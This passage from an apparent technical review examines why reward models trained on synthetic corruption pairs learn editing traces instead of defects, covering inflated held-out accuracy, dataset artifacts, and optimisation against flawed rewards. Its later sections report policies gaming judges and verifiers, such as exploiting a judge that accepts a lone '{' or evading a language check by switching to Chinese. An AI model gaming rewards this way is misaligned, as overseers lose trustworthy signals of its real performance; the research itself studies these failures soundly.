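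More data of the same kind may not help either. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026), a network behaves roughly as if it were compressing its training labels. It moves to a more complex feature only when that feature shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of the feature's own description. If the trace already predicts every label, learning the defect would not make the description of the labels any shorter.

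Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks. A reward model starts from a pre-trained language model, which may already represent some facts in an easily readable form. The defect could therefore also be a fairly simple feature, so the extreme results of Shah and colleagues are better treated as a possible risk for reward models than as a prediction.

### Pairs that the source labels

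Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran the closest large test with language models. They trained policies by DPO instead of training reward models, but the DPO loss has the Bradley-Terry form. It replaces the score with an implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

so a response scores well if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy.

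Wang and colleagues used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts in the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They tested the trained policies on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5.

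| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Model's own | 0.64 | 0.31–0.69 |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 0.56 | 0.30–0.66 |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 0.50 | 0.33–0.69 |
| Best of 11 models, by reward model | Worst of the 11 | 0.30 | 0.04–0.39 |
| Human-labelled original pair | Same pair | 0.27 | 0.04–0.41 |
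| Best of six peer models, by reward model | Worst of the six | 0.26 | 0.03–0.45 |
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 0.16 | 0.01–0.29 |

When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. When both responses in each pair came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and remained fairly high. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. On the self-generated pairs, the scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

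They conclude that the policies learned superficial differences in style instead of safety. The loss curve is what we would expect from the two-feature example. A loss near zero means that margins are large on almost every pair, which leaves almost no gradient for anything the policy had not yet learned. The form of the implicit reward may add to the effect, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its words, so a small shift in style on each of several hundred words can produce a wide margin.

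The damage was specific to safety. In a parallel experiment with 10,000 general prompts, the seven datasets produced nearly the same results on five standard benchmarks, with averages from 0.56 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the feature responsible. They used the pairs that set a human-chosen response against the model's own, where attack success was 0.51. It was 0.49 after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 0.60 after they removed formatting artefacts such as list symbols and speaker labels, and 0.53 when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. They infer that less visible factors are responsible.

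These controls are weak evidence in either direction. With 100 test requests, chance could produce differences of this size. Each control also removed only one difference within the pairs, and none addressed word choice, which accounted for most of the fingerprint in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues also did not repeat the controls on the GPT-4o pairs.

Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest where the linear classifier separated the pairs moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs encourage models to learn shortcuts, while pairs that are hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets that also differ in who wrote the responses and who chose the labels.

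### Other explanations for the safety results

How the responses are labelled matters a great deal. In the first three rows of the table, responses are labelled by their source, so the model's own response always loses. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the responses. For each of the six models, these four datasets all led to lower attack success than any of the first three. The pool of 11 models included GPT-4o, so text from a stronger model did not by itself cause the high rates.

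This fits the idea that policies learn to recognise the source when the source determines the label. But some of the damage could also come from wrong labels, which is a simpler explanation. The fine-tuned model may have refused a harmful request that the human-chosen response partly answered, and labelling by source would then teach the policy that refusing is worse. To separate the two explanations, one could have a judge check the labels and train only on pairs in which the chosen response is safer.

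Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a third explanation, that DPO mostly teaches a policy to imitate the chosen responses. They used UltraFeedback prompts and measured scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. When they kept the best chosen responses and varied the quality of the rejected ones, scores ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5. When they kept the worst rejected responses and varied the chosen ones, scores ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. They also show that if the policy keeps generating new rejected responses during training, DPO is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

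Imitation could explain the results for human-chosen responses if some of those responses were harmful. It explains the GPT-4o results less well, because GPT-4o would probably refuse most harmful requests. The approximation also requires small margins, but the near-zero loss in Wang and colleagues' runs means the margins soon became large.

Another result from Pan and colleagues supports the shortcut explanation. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the reward that DPO implicitly learns is

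$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}$$

When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the policy writes every rejected one, the ideal reward is the log of the ratio between GPT-4o's probability of writing a given text and the policy's. This makes the reward a detector of GPT-4o's writing. The same formula holds, up to a constant for each prompt, for a separate reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, if that model is flexible enough to represent the ratio.

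*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) disputes that models learn mostly from the chosen response. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by DPO on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold section headings. The model learned to write more sections even when neither response in a pair had enough. Fine-tuning on the chosen response could not use that difference. So a policy can learn the direction in which two responses differ, including when they differ in formatting.

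*More is Less* compared whole responses, which is the main limit on applying its results to corruption pairs. A response from GPT-4o and one from a small model differ in almost every sentence, so the trace is probably much stronger than in an edited response that keeps most of the original. The responses in a corruption pair are also not independent, because the editor works from the chosen response. Finally, attack success measures what a policy does after training. A reward model's failure would appear as wrong rankings of natural errors, which Wang and colleagues had no reason to measure.

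## How easy negatives inflate held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of pairs set aside before training that it ranks correctly. This check catches a model that has merely memorised its training pairs, but not one that relies on the editing trace. A random split of one pipeline's pairs puts the same editor, instructions and stock phrases in both sets, so a reward model that has learned to penalise "It is important to note that" will do as well on the held-out pairs as on the training pairs.

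The rejected responses in such a test set are easy negatives, meaning that a model can recognise them without recognising their defects.

### The arithmetic of an easy test set

Let $q$ be the share of test pairs that the trace decides, and suppose the reward model ranks all of these correctly. Let $a$ be its accuracy on the rest. Held-out accuracy is then

$$A = q + (1-q)\,a$$

If the model can rank 90 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly from the editing trace alone, and ranks 60 per cent of the rest correctly, its held-out accuracy is $A = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. Natural errors carry no editing trace, so its accuracy on them is about 60 per cent, provided they are about as hard as the pairs without a usable trace. The reward with the 9-to-1 split had the same problem. Accuracy on natural errors could fall below 60 per cent if the policy sometimes uses the editor's stock phrases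 in its good responses.

Now compare this model with one that detects the defect itself, though imperfectly:

| Reward model | Held-out pairs | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the trace | 96% | about 60% |
| Detects the defect | 85% | 85% |

A developer who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the first model, which is 25 percentage points less accurate on the errors the policy makes. Developers can make the same mistake whenever they use held-out accuracy to choose between checkpoints, learning rates or datasets.

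Held-out accuracy also rises very little when the model gets better at judging the defect. With $q = 0.9$, increasing $a$ from 0.6 to 0.7 raises $A$ only from 96 to 97 per cent. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error at 96 per cent is about 1.2 points, so the developer could easily miss the improvement. A larger test set would narrow the margin of error but leave $q$ unchanged, so a model that guesses on every pair without a decisive trace would still score 95 per cent.

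The developer cannot work out $a$ from $A$ alone, because a model that is very good at the task and doesn't use the trace could also score 96 per cent. They also need an estimate of how many pairs a model can get right without doing the task. In 2018, researchers in natural language inference found a way to make such an estimate.

### Clues in language inference data

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read image captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task cannot be done as intended without the premise, but the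 classifier still labelled 67.0 per cent of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

The clues came from the workers' habits. They often contradicted a caption by adding "nobody" or "never". To write a hypothesis that was true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one such as "animal", and to write one that might be true, they often invented a purpose. The example in their instructions did the same, changing dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" and adding a stick for some puppies to catch. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers to make similar changes. An editing model that receives the same instruction thousands of times could develop habits in much the same way.

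Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier reached 69.0 per cent on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. Two of the datasets resemble corruption pairs because a program made the hypotheses by editing the premise. In one, FN+, the program made false hypotheses by replacing one word with a poor substitute, which sometimes broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". The classifier scored 61.1 per cent there, compared with 57.5 for guessing the most common label. In the other, DPR, the program replaced a pronoun with either the right noun or the wrong one, and the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. This may be because DPR's true and false hypotheses went through the same kind of edit, although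 the dataset is also small, with only about 3,400 pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues also measured how much the clues had inflated published results. They called a test item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise, then tested three strong models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5 per cent on the full SNLI test set, 93.4 on the easy items and 72.7 on the hard ones. The easy items make up 67 per cent of the test set, and $0.67 \times 93.4 + 0.33 \times 72.7 = 86.6$, which matches the full score up to rounding. This is the accuracy formula with a score of 93.4 per cent on the easy share instead of a perfect one.

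The 72.7 per cent is only a rough estimate of what DIIN could do without clues. Some of the hard items contain a clue that points to the wrong label, such as "not" in a true hypothesis. A model that relies on clues will do worse on these than on items with no clue. For a related reason, Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the easy items would fix the dataset. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, and it would become a clue to them.

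*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models, and classifiers could again predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, possibly because the models write in similar ways. If editors also leave similar traces, a reward model could rely on those traces and still do well on corruption pairs from an editor that was not in its training data.

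SNLI remains in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading clues to contradiction. Its remedy gives less weight in training to examples that a model can easily classify from the hypothesis alone. Removing the remedy lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether the remedy works, because a model can use the same clues to score well on the SNLI test set.

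### Filtering out the easy negatives

People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, but a language model wrote most of the wrong answers in SWAG, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. This makes SWAG more like a set of corruption pairs. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, and the right ending is usually the one that followed in the video. For example, a woman who sits down at a piano sets her fingers on the keys.

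Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG* because machine-written endings might be recognisable by their style. They had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They then split the questions at random into a training part and a test part, and trained a group of small classifiers on the training part to identify the real endings from stylistic features such as length, perplexity and word choice. In the test part, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers identified easily with ones that the classifiers rated as more likely to be real. They repeated this with a new random split each time until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions. Humans answered 88 per cent correctly, and the best models of the time less than 60 per cent.

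Within months, a new language model called BERT scored over 86 per cent. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how. BERT scored 86.7 per cent on the normal questions and still scored 74.8 per cent with only the four endings and no caption. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4 per cent. For most questions, then, BERT could pick out the real ending from the words it contained, regardless of their order.

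The filter had removed only the clues that its own small classifiers could detect. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from the original generator never fell below roughly 75 per cent, because that generator could not produce enough endings that fooled it. On endings from GPT, a stronger generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

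For a new dataset, HellaSwag, GPT wrote wrong endings and BERT filtered them. The dataset added longer passages from how-to articles, and people removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. Humans scored 95.6 per cent on it, while BERT scored 47.3 per cent even after training on HellaSwag's own questions. When trained on SWAG instead, BERT scored 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag overall and only 28 per cent on the how-to articles.

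The fall from 86.7 to 34.6 per cent overstates how much BERT relied on the clues, because HellaSwag's questions were chosen to be hard for BERT. Comparing 47.3 with 34.6 is fairer because both scores are on HellaSwag, and the gap suggests that much of what BERT learned from SWAG was specific to SWAG. Much larger models have since come close to the human score on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues had warned that a future model might do this by finding new spurious patterns, so a high score alone would not show whether the model understood the situations.

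In 2023, *SugarCrepe* used text-only models to show the same fault in tests of image captions. At least one later caption test includes a check for this fault in its own false captions.

### Random errors and plausible errors

Adversarial filtering matters because a model's score can depend heavily on how conspicuous the errors are. *Trust but Verify* (Jhingran, 2026) measured this with a masked diffusion model, which writes text by filling in blanks over many steps and normally treats the text around a blank as correct. Jhingran fine-tuned a 170-million-parameter model to also estimate the probability of each surrounding token and replace the unlikely ones.

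During fine-tuning, the errors in the surrounding text were random tokens from the vocabulary. When 10 per cent of the surrounding tokens in test passages were random errors, the model caught 96 per cent of them. When Jhingran then tested it on plausible errors, which GPT-2 had chosen to fit the preceding words, it caught 15 per cent.

Another copy of the model was trained on a mixture that included more plausible errors, such as tokens with similar meanings and the base model's own guesses. It still caught 96 per cent of the random errors and now caught 35 per cent of the plausible ones. It wrongly changed 1.28 per cent of correct tokens, up from 0.83 per cent, but the share of its changes that were made to real errors also rose, from 67 to 75 per cent, so the improvement did not come only from changing more tokens. GPT-2's errors differed from everything in either training mixture, so this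 is a fair test of whether the skill carries over to a new source of errors.

The overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test set. If 90 per cent of the errors were random and 10 per cent plausible, the original fine-tuned model would catch about 88 per cent of them. With the proportions reversed, the same model would catch about 23 per cent. A developer whose pipeline inserts mostly conspicuous errors would report a score close to 88 per cent.

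Jhingran's result comes from one small model with one training run per setting, and the model replaces tokens instead of ranking responses. Plausible errors also did little harm in these experiments, since they hardly affected the nearby text that the model filled in. But Jhingran notes that the tests left out swapped names and numbers, which can be both plausible and harmful, as when a response puts Aldrin in orbit instead of Collins.

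### Test pairs with a common source

A random split can also inflate accuracy when several examples derive from the same original. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) demonstrated this in *RXSynth* with bugs in Java code. They started with 170 real pairs, each containing a method that crashed and the same method after a developer repaired it. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote new pairs that imitated one or two real ones at a time, and 4,275 passed validation. Each synthetic pair came with a record of the real bugs it imitated.

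One of their tasks was to judge whether a single method was the buggy version or the repaired one. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on measurements of the synthetic methods and tested it on the real ones. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.83 when the training set included imitations of the test bugs and 0.57 when they removed them. Seven types of model trained without those imitations scored between 0.55 and 0.61, and a random forest trained on other real bugs reached about 0.64.

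AUROC remained 0.81 when Eslamloo and Roy cut the overlapping training set to 2,720 pairs, so less training data doesn't explain the drop. Claude hadn't copied the examples either, since even the synthetic method closest to a real one had an overlap score of only 0.448 on runs of five tokens, where 1 would mean identical sets of runs. The classifier apparently benefited from looser similarities between an imitation and its source. However, nobody can recompute the 0.83 because the original predictions behind it no longer exist.

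A corruption pipeline creates the same kind of overlap if it makes several corrupted versions of each response. A random split of the pairs would put the same original response in both the training and test sets, with a different corrupted version in each. Keeping all pairs from one original in the same set prevents this, but the editor's trace would still appear in both sets.

This task is also closer than pair comparison to how a Bradley-Terry reward model works, because such a model scores each text separately. The task was hard even for frontier models. GPT-5.5 recognised 97.6 per cent of the buggy methods, but it also called 58.8 per cent of the repaired ones buggy. When shown both versions, it identified the buggy one in 98.2 per cent of pairs. Yes-or-no answers may understate how well a model could rank the methods with graded scores, but the gap suggests that the contrast between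 two versions supplies information that neither gives alone.

### Real pairs can carry the same cue

An alternative to measuring held-out accuracy is to test on real errors. Eslamloo and Roy did this for pair comparison, in which the model is given both methods and picks the buggy one. They fine-tuned two small models of code, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on synthetic pairs only, again leaving out imitations of the test bugs. On the 170 real pairs, CodeBERT averaged 70.4 per cent and CodeT5 74.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

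This does not establish that the models had learned something about bugs, because a rule that only compares length beats both of them without any training. Real repairs tend to add code, such as a check for a missing value. The repaired method had more tokens in 78.8 per cent of the real pairs, the same number in 11.8 per cent and fewer in 9.4 per cent. The rule always calls the longer method the repaired one and gets half credit for ties, so it scores 84.7 per cent.

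Eslamloo and Roy then looked at the 36 pairs in which the repair added no tokens:

| Method | All 170 real pairs | 36 pairs with no added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer method is the repaired one | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT, trained on synthetic pairs | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| CodeT5, trained on synthetic pairs | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no task training | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, no task training | 98.2% | 94.4% |
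| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no task training | 97.6% | 97.2% |

CodeBERT and CodeT5 fell to about chance on the 36 pairs. By subtraction, they scored about 75 and 81 per cent on the other 134, so nearly all of their advantage over guessing came from pairs in which the repair had added code. The two frontier models stayed above 94 per cent, which shows that the 36 pairs contain enough information to find the bug. However, these models may have seen some of the public projects during pre-training, so their scores could partly reflect memorization.

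The result for the smaller models has other possible explanations. A modest real ability could go unnoticed in only 36 pairs. CodeBERT and CodeT5 could also read only 512 tokens of each pair, and almost 72 per cent of the real pairs were longer than that. On the 48 pairs that fitted, CodeBERT scored 86.7 per cent and the length rule scored 87.5 per cent. This is consistent with CodeBERT relying on length and doing worse when it couldn't see where the methods ended. But truncation could also have hidden the bug, including in some of the 36 pairs.

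Claude wrote both methods in each synthetic pair, so a generator fingerprint is unlikely to have separated them. The useful cue was the direction in which size and vocabulary changed from bug to repair. Simple classifiers trained on these differences in the synthetic pairs scored 82.1 and 83.2 per cent on the real pairs, so the synthetic repairs differed from their bugs in much the same surface features as the real ones, and the classifiers didn't need to understand the bugs. CodeBERT and CodeT5 were scored only on real pairs, so the results don't show how much higher they would have scored on a random split of the synthetic pairs.

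In many of these pairs, the difference in length is part of the defect, as it was in the shortened database command. But a reward model has to compare separate attempts at a task as well as a faulty method with its repair, and a model that prefers longer code would score a long wrong attempt above a short correct one. In the accuracy formula, $q$ can remain high on real pairs if they share a cue with the training data. A test on natural errors therefore needs a separate score for the pairs in which that cue is absent or favours the worse response.

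## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

During optimisation, the reward model scores only responses that the policy wrote, so its accuracy on corruption pairs matters less than how its scores vary among the policy's responses. This variation depends mainly on whether the editing trace was in the rejected or the chosen responses in the reward model's training data.

### When the trace was in the rejected responses

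In degradation pairs, the editor rewrites the rejected response, so the reward model learns to give low scores to the editor's wording, such as "It is important to note that". A policy that seldom uses this wording is seldom penalised. A response that says Aldrin stayed in orbit then scores about as well as one that correctly names Collins, so optimisation has little effect on how often the policy makes the mistake.

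The effect of missing the defect is easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling. Suppose 20 per cent of the policy's responses contain the defect. If the reward depends neither on the defect nor on anything correlated with it, the highest-scoring response is defective 20 per cent of the time, however many samples the policy writes. Selecting with a perfect detector would give a defective response only if all $N$ samples were defective, which has a probability of $0.2^N$, or 0.16 per cent at $N = 4$.

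The reward with the 9-to-1 split, which subtracts only 0.5 for a defect, lies between these extremes. If the noise in its scores is independent across responses, the selected response is defective about 10 per cent of the time at $N = 4$ and 6 per cent at $N = 16$.

The defect can also become more common. Suppose the reward does not depend on the defect but is higher for every response with exact figures than for any response without them. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the policy's responses are defective, and that exact figures appear in 60 per cent of these, because the policy invents them, and in 20 per cent of sound responses. Exact figures then appear in 28 per cent of all responses, and 43 per cent of the responses that contain them are defective. If the response with the highest reward is selected, drawing more samples makes it more likely that the selected response contains exact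 figures, so its chance of being defective rises from 20 per cent towards 43 per cent.

| What the reward responds to | Defective at N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defect, perfectly | 20% | 0.16% | almost 0% |
| The defect, weakly | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Nothing related to the defect | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Exact figures | 20% | 34% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning allows a similar calculation. The objective that combines the average reward with a penalty for straying from the reference policy has a known solution:

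$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that, for some prompt, the defect lowers a response's score by $b$, something that accompanies the defect raises it by $c$, and the rest of the score follows the same distribution in defective and sound responses. The ratio of defective to sound responses then changes by a factor of

$$e^{(c-b)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting rate of 20 per cent, even a weak penalty of $b = 0.5$ lowers the defect rate to 8 per cent if no bonus opposes it ($c = 0$). With a bonus of $c = 1$, the rate rises to 40 per cent. A penalty of 5 would bring it below 0.01 per cent despite the same bonus. If a reward model has mostly learned the trace, its other preferences can therefore easily outweigh its penalty for the defect. A smaller $\beta$ moves the rate further in the same direction.

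### When the policy does use the editor's wording

Some policies will already use the wording that the reward model penalises. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) includes a comparable case with a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier checks answers and gives a reward of 1 to those it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. The policies had to add and subtract long decimals, and in one experiment the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The policies stopped using the marker and then reached nearly the same final accuracy as with an accurate verifier.

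A policy optimised against a reward model trained on corruption pairs would probably also start by dropping the editor's wording, but the second step would differ. That verifier was accurate once the marker had gone, whereas the reward model would be left with only its weak response to the defect.

A policy can also change its text in undesirable ways to avoid a penalty. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A milder version could happen if the editor silently corrected typos when creating the degradation pairs, since the policy could then raise its score by making more typos.

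### Synthetic errors and a model's own errors

More realistic corruptions may not solve the problem, even though a model that has seen every kind of error the policy makes ought to detect them in use. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, but they studied self-correction, in which a model has to notice and repair mistakes in its own working, and did not train a reward model.

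They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model on correct worked solutions. For the other copy, a program inserted one to four wrong steps at random places in 20 per cent of the solutions, following each with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so this copy learned to announce and repair mistakes without learning to make them.

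The team designed the wrong steps to resemble real mistakes. For multiplication, they looked at the mistakes made by models trained on correct solutions and wrote a program that made the same kinds of mistake, such as a forgotten carry or a wrong digit. They took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program produce 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the first error occurred. These included the exact natural error in 95.3 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0 per cent for Llama and 99.0 per cent for Gemma. They did not run this check for Sudoku.

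The recognition test used solutions cut off straight after the first error, and the model then continued them. Some errors came from the program and others from the copy trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised synthetic errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

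Error recognition fell sharply in every combination of model and task except Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Even there, the share of errors that the model also corrected fell from 99 to 40 per cent. In a quarter of the failures, it repeated the original mistake. Training on synthetic errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama but nothing for Gemma.

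A generator fingerprint can't explain the drop, because the program wrote the wrong steps in the same format as the correct ones. But the program placed its errors at random, whereas a model makes mistakes at the steps that are hard for it. A random error is therefore often a number the model would have given a low probability, while a natural error is the number to which a copy of the same model gave the highest probability. A reward model that starts from the policy's own weights could thus learn to rely on low probability as an editing trace. Jhingran's model had a similar weakness, missing most plausible errors after it was trained on random ones.

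Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their measurements fits it. The program imitated Qwen2.5's errors better than Gemma's, giving the exact natural error a probability above 15 per cent in about 70 per cent of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions, compared with 30 per cent of Gemma's. Qwen2.5 also kept most of its recognition. But it was much better at multiplication, with 92 per cent accuracy after training on correct solutions, so it may have been better at checking the steps.

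### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

The drop could also occur because models are bad at noticing their own mistakes, whatever their training data. Tsui (2025) measured this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the relative fall in accuracy when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. A model that is right 50 per cent of the time when the error is the user's, but 20 per cent when it is the model's own, has a blind spot of $1 - 0.2/0.5$, or 60 per cent. The average over 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error.

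This blind spot doesn't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, who presented both kinds of error as part of the model's own working. If attribution were the whole problem, the models should have missed the synthetic errors too.

Tsui also tested errors that the models had really made. Even when these appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to correct many of these errors. A model that forgets a carry when it multiplies may forget it again when it checks. Models would then recognise fewer natural errors, however good the synthetic ones were.

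The Sudoku results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 recognised only 8 per cent of natural errors there, even though checking a move is much easier than finding one. But nobody measured how well the synthetic Sudoku errors covered the natural ones, so the low figure could come from kinds of mistake that the training data lacked. Coverage was nearly complete for Gemma's multiplication result, but checking a multiplication is about as hard as solving it.

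A checker from a different model family, trained on the same synthetic errors, would help distinguish the explanations. If it detected the natural errors, the problem would be weaknesses that a checker shares with the model it checks. Developers of reward models would then face a dilemma, because the evidence from Malik and colleagues favours a shared lineage.

### When the trace was in the chosen responses

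In improvement pairs, the editor writes the chosen response, so the editor's wording raises the score. The policy can then increase its reward by copying that wording without correcting anything. For example, "It is important to note that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, while Buzz Aldrin remained in orbit" could outscore a plain response that correctly says Michael Collins remained in orbit.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple trace by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the chosen responses in their training data. They then trained two pairwise reward models, one on this data alone and the other on this data plus extra pairs designed to stop such features from predicting the label. Next they sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the same phrase to a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of them, and had each reward model choose the best.

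The phrase was unrelated to the quality of these responses, so a reward model whose scores were unaffected by it would select responses containing it at the rate at which Liu and colleagues had added it. A reward model that always scored responses with the phrase highest would select one whenever one was available. At a rate of 5 per cent, that would be 34 per cent of the time with 8 samples and 96 per cent with 64. A trace can therefore affect selection even if nine tenths of the chosen responses lack it. Liu and colleagues found that the reward model trained with the extra pairs was more robust to the phrase than the ordinary one.

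The experiment does not show that a policy would learn to write the phrase, because the researchers added it to the samples themselves.

In the unmodified training data, about 60 per cent of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, so length was already a chosen-side cue. When selecting from 8 samples, the ordinary reward model picked responses averaging 3,072 characters, compared with 1,770 for the other reward model. With 64 samples, the averages were 2,992 and 1,770. The ordinary reward model evidently favoured length, but it can't simply have picked the longest response, because the average would then have risen with more samples. These were general preference pairs, so the cue did not necessarily come from synthetic editing.

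### Which rewarded patterns a policy finds

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes during training, so a policy that never opens with the editor's stock phrase is never rewarded for it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) uses this to predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. The judges were language models that accepted or rejected a policy's answer to a mathematics problem after comparing it with the reference answer. Some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

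For each such pattern, they measured how often the policy wrote it before training, $\hat p$, and how often the judge accepted it, FPR (the false-positive rate). With $n$ responses per training step, the pattern's exposure is

$$n \cdot \hat p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

which is the number of rewarded responses per step that one would expect at the start. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns by itself. They made up only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the policy did not exploit any of them in control runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, at different rates, before reinforcement learning began.

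The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one with the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, exposure again predicted which would be exploited first every time, even though either the policy's habits or the judge's errors alone would have predicted the other pattern. The evidence comes from one small policy, and planting the patterns meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs.

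In the main runs, a policy began to exploit a pattern after collecting between 234 and 804 rewarded responses that contained it. If roughly the same range applies to an editor's phrase, a phrase that appears in one response in 10,000 would probably be too rare for the policy to exploit, because at 256 responses per step it would turn up only about 8 times in 300 steps. A phrase that appears in 2 per cent of responses would turn up 300 times within 60 steps, even if it did not become more common.

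A policy may most easily exploit traces in the chosen responses when those traces are ordinary. Generator fingerprints consist largely of common words and formatting that most policies already use. A rigid template from an editor's instructions may be a better clue to which response was chosen in the training pairs, but the policy may write it too rarely for optimisation to reinforce it.

A policy often makes natural errors from the start of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a policy trained on wrong answers generated by the base model reached an average reward 149 per cent higher than one trained on clean data. It attributes this to the high probability that the policy already gave those answers. If a reward model favours a feature that accompanies a natural error, the policy will likewise have many opportunities to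 collect that reward.

The rest of the reward also matters. Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group. In a group of eight in which a share $q$ receives the reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of

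$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the responses on hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems.

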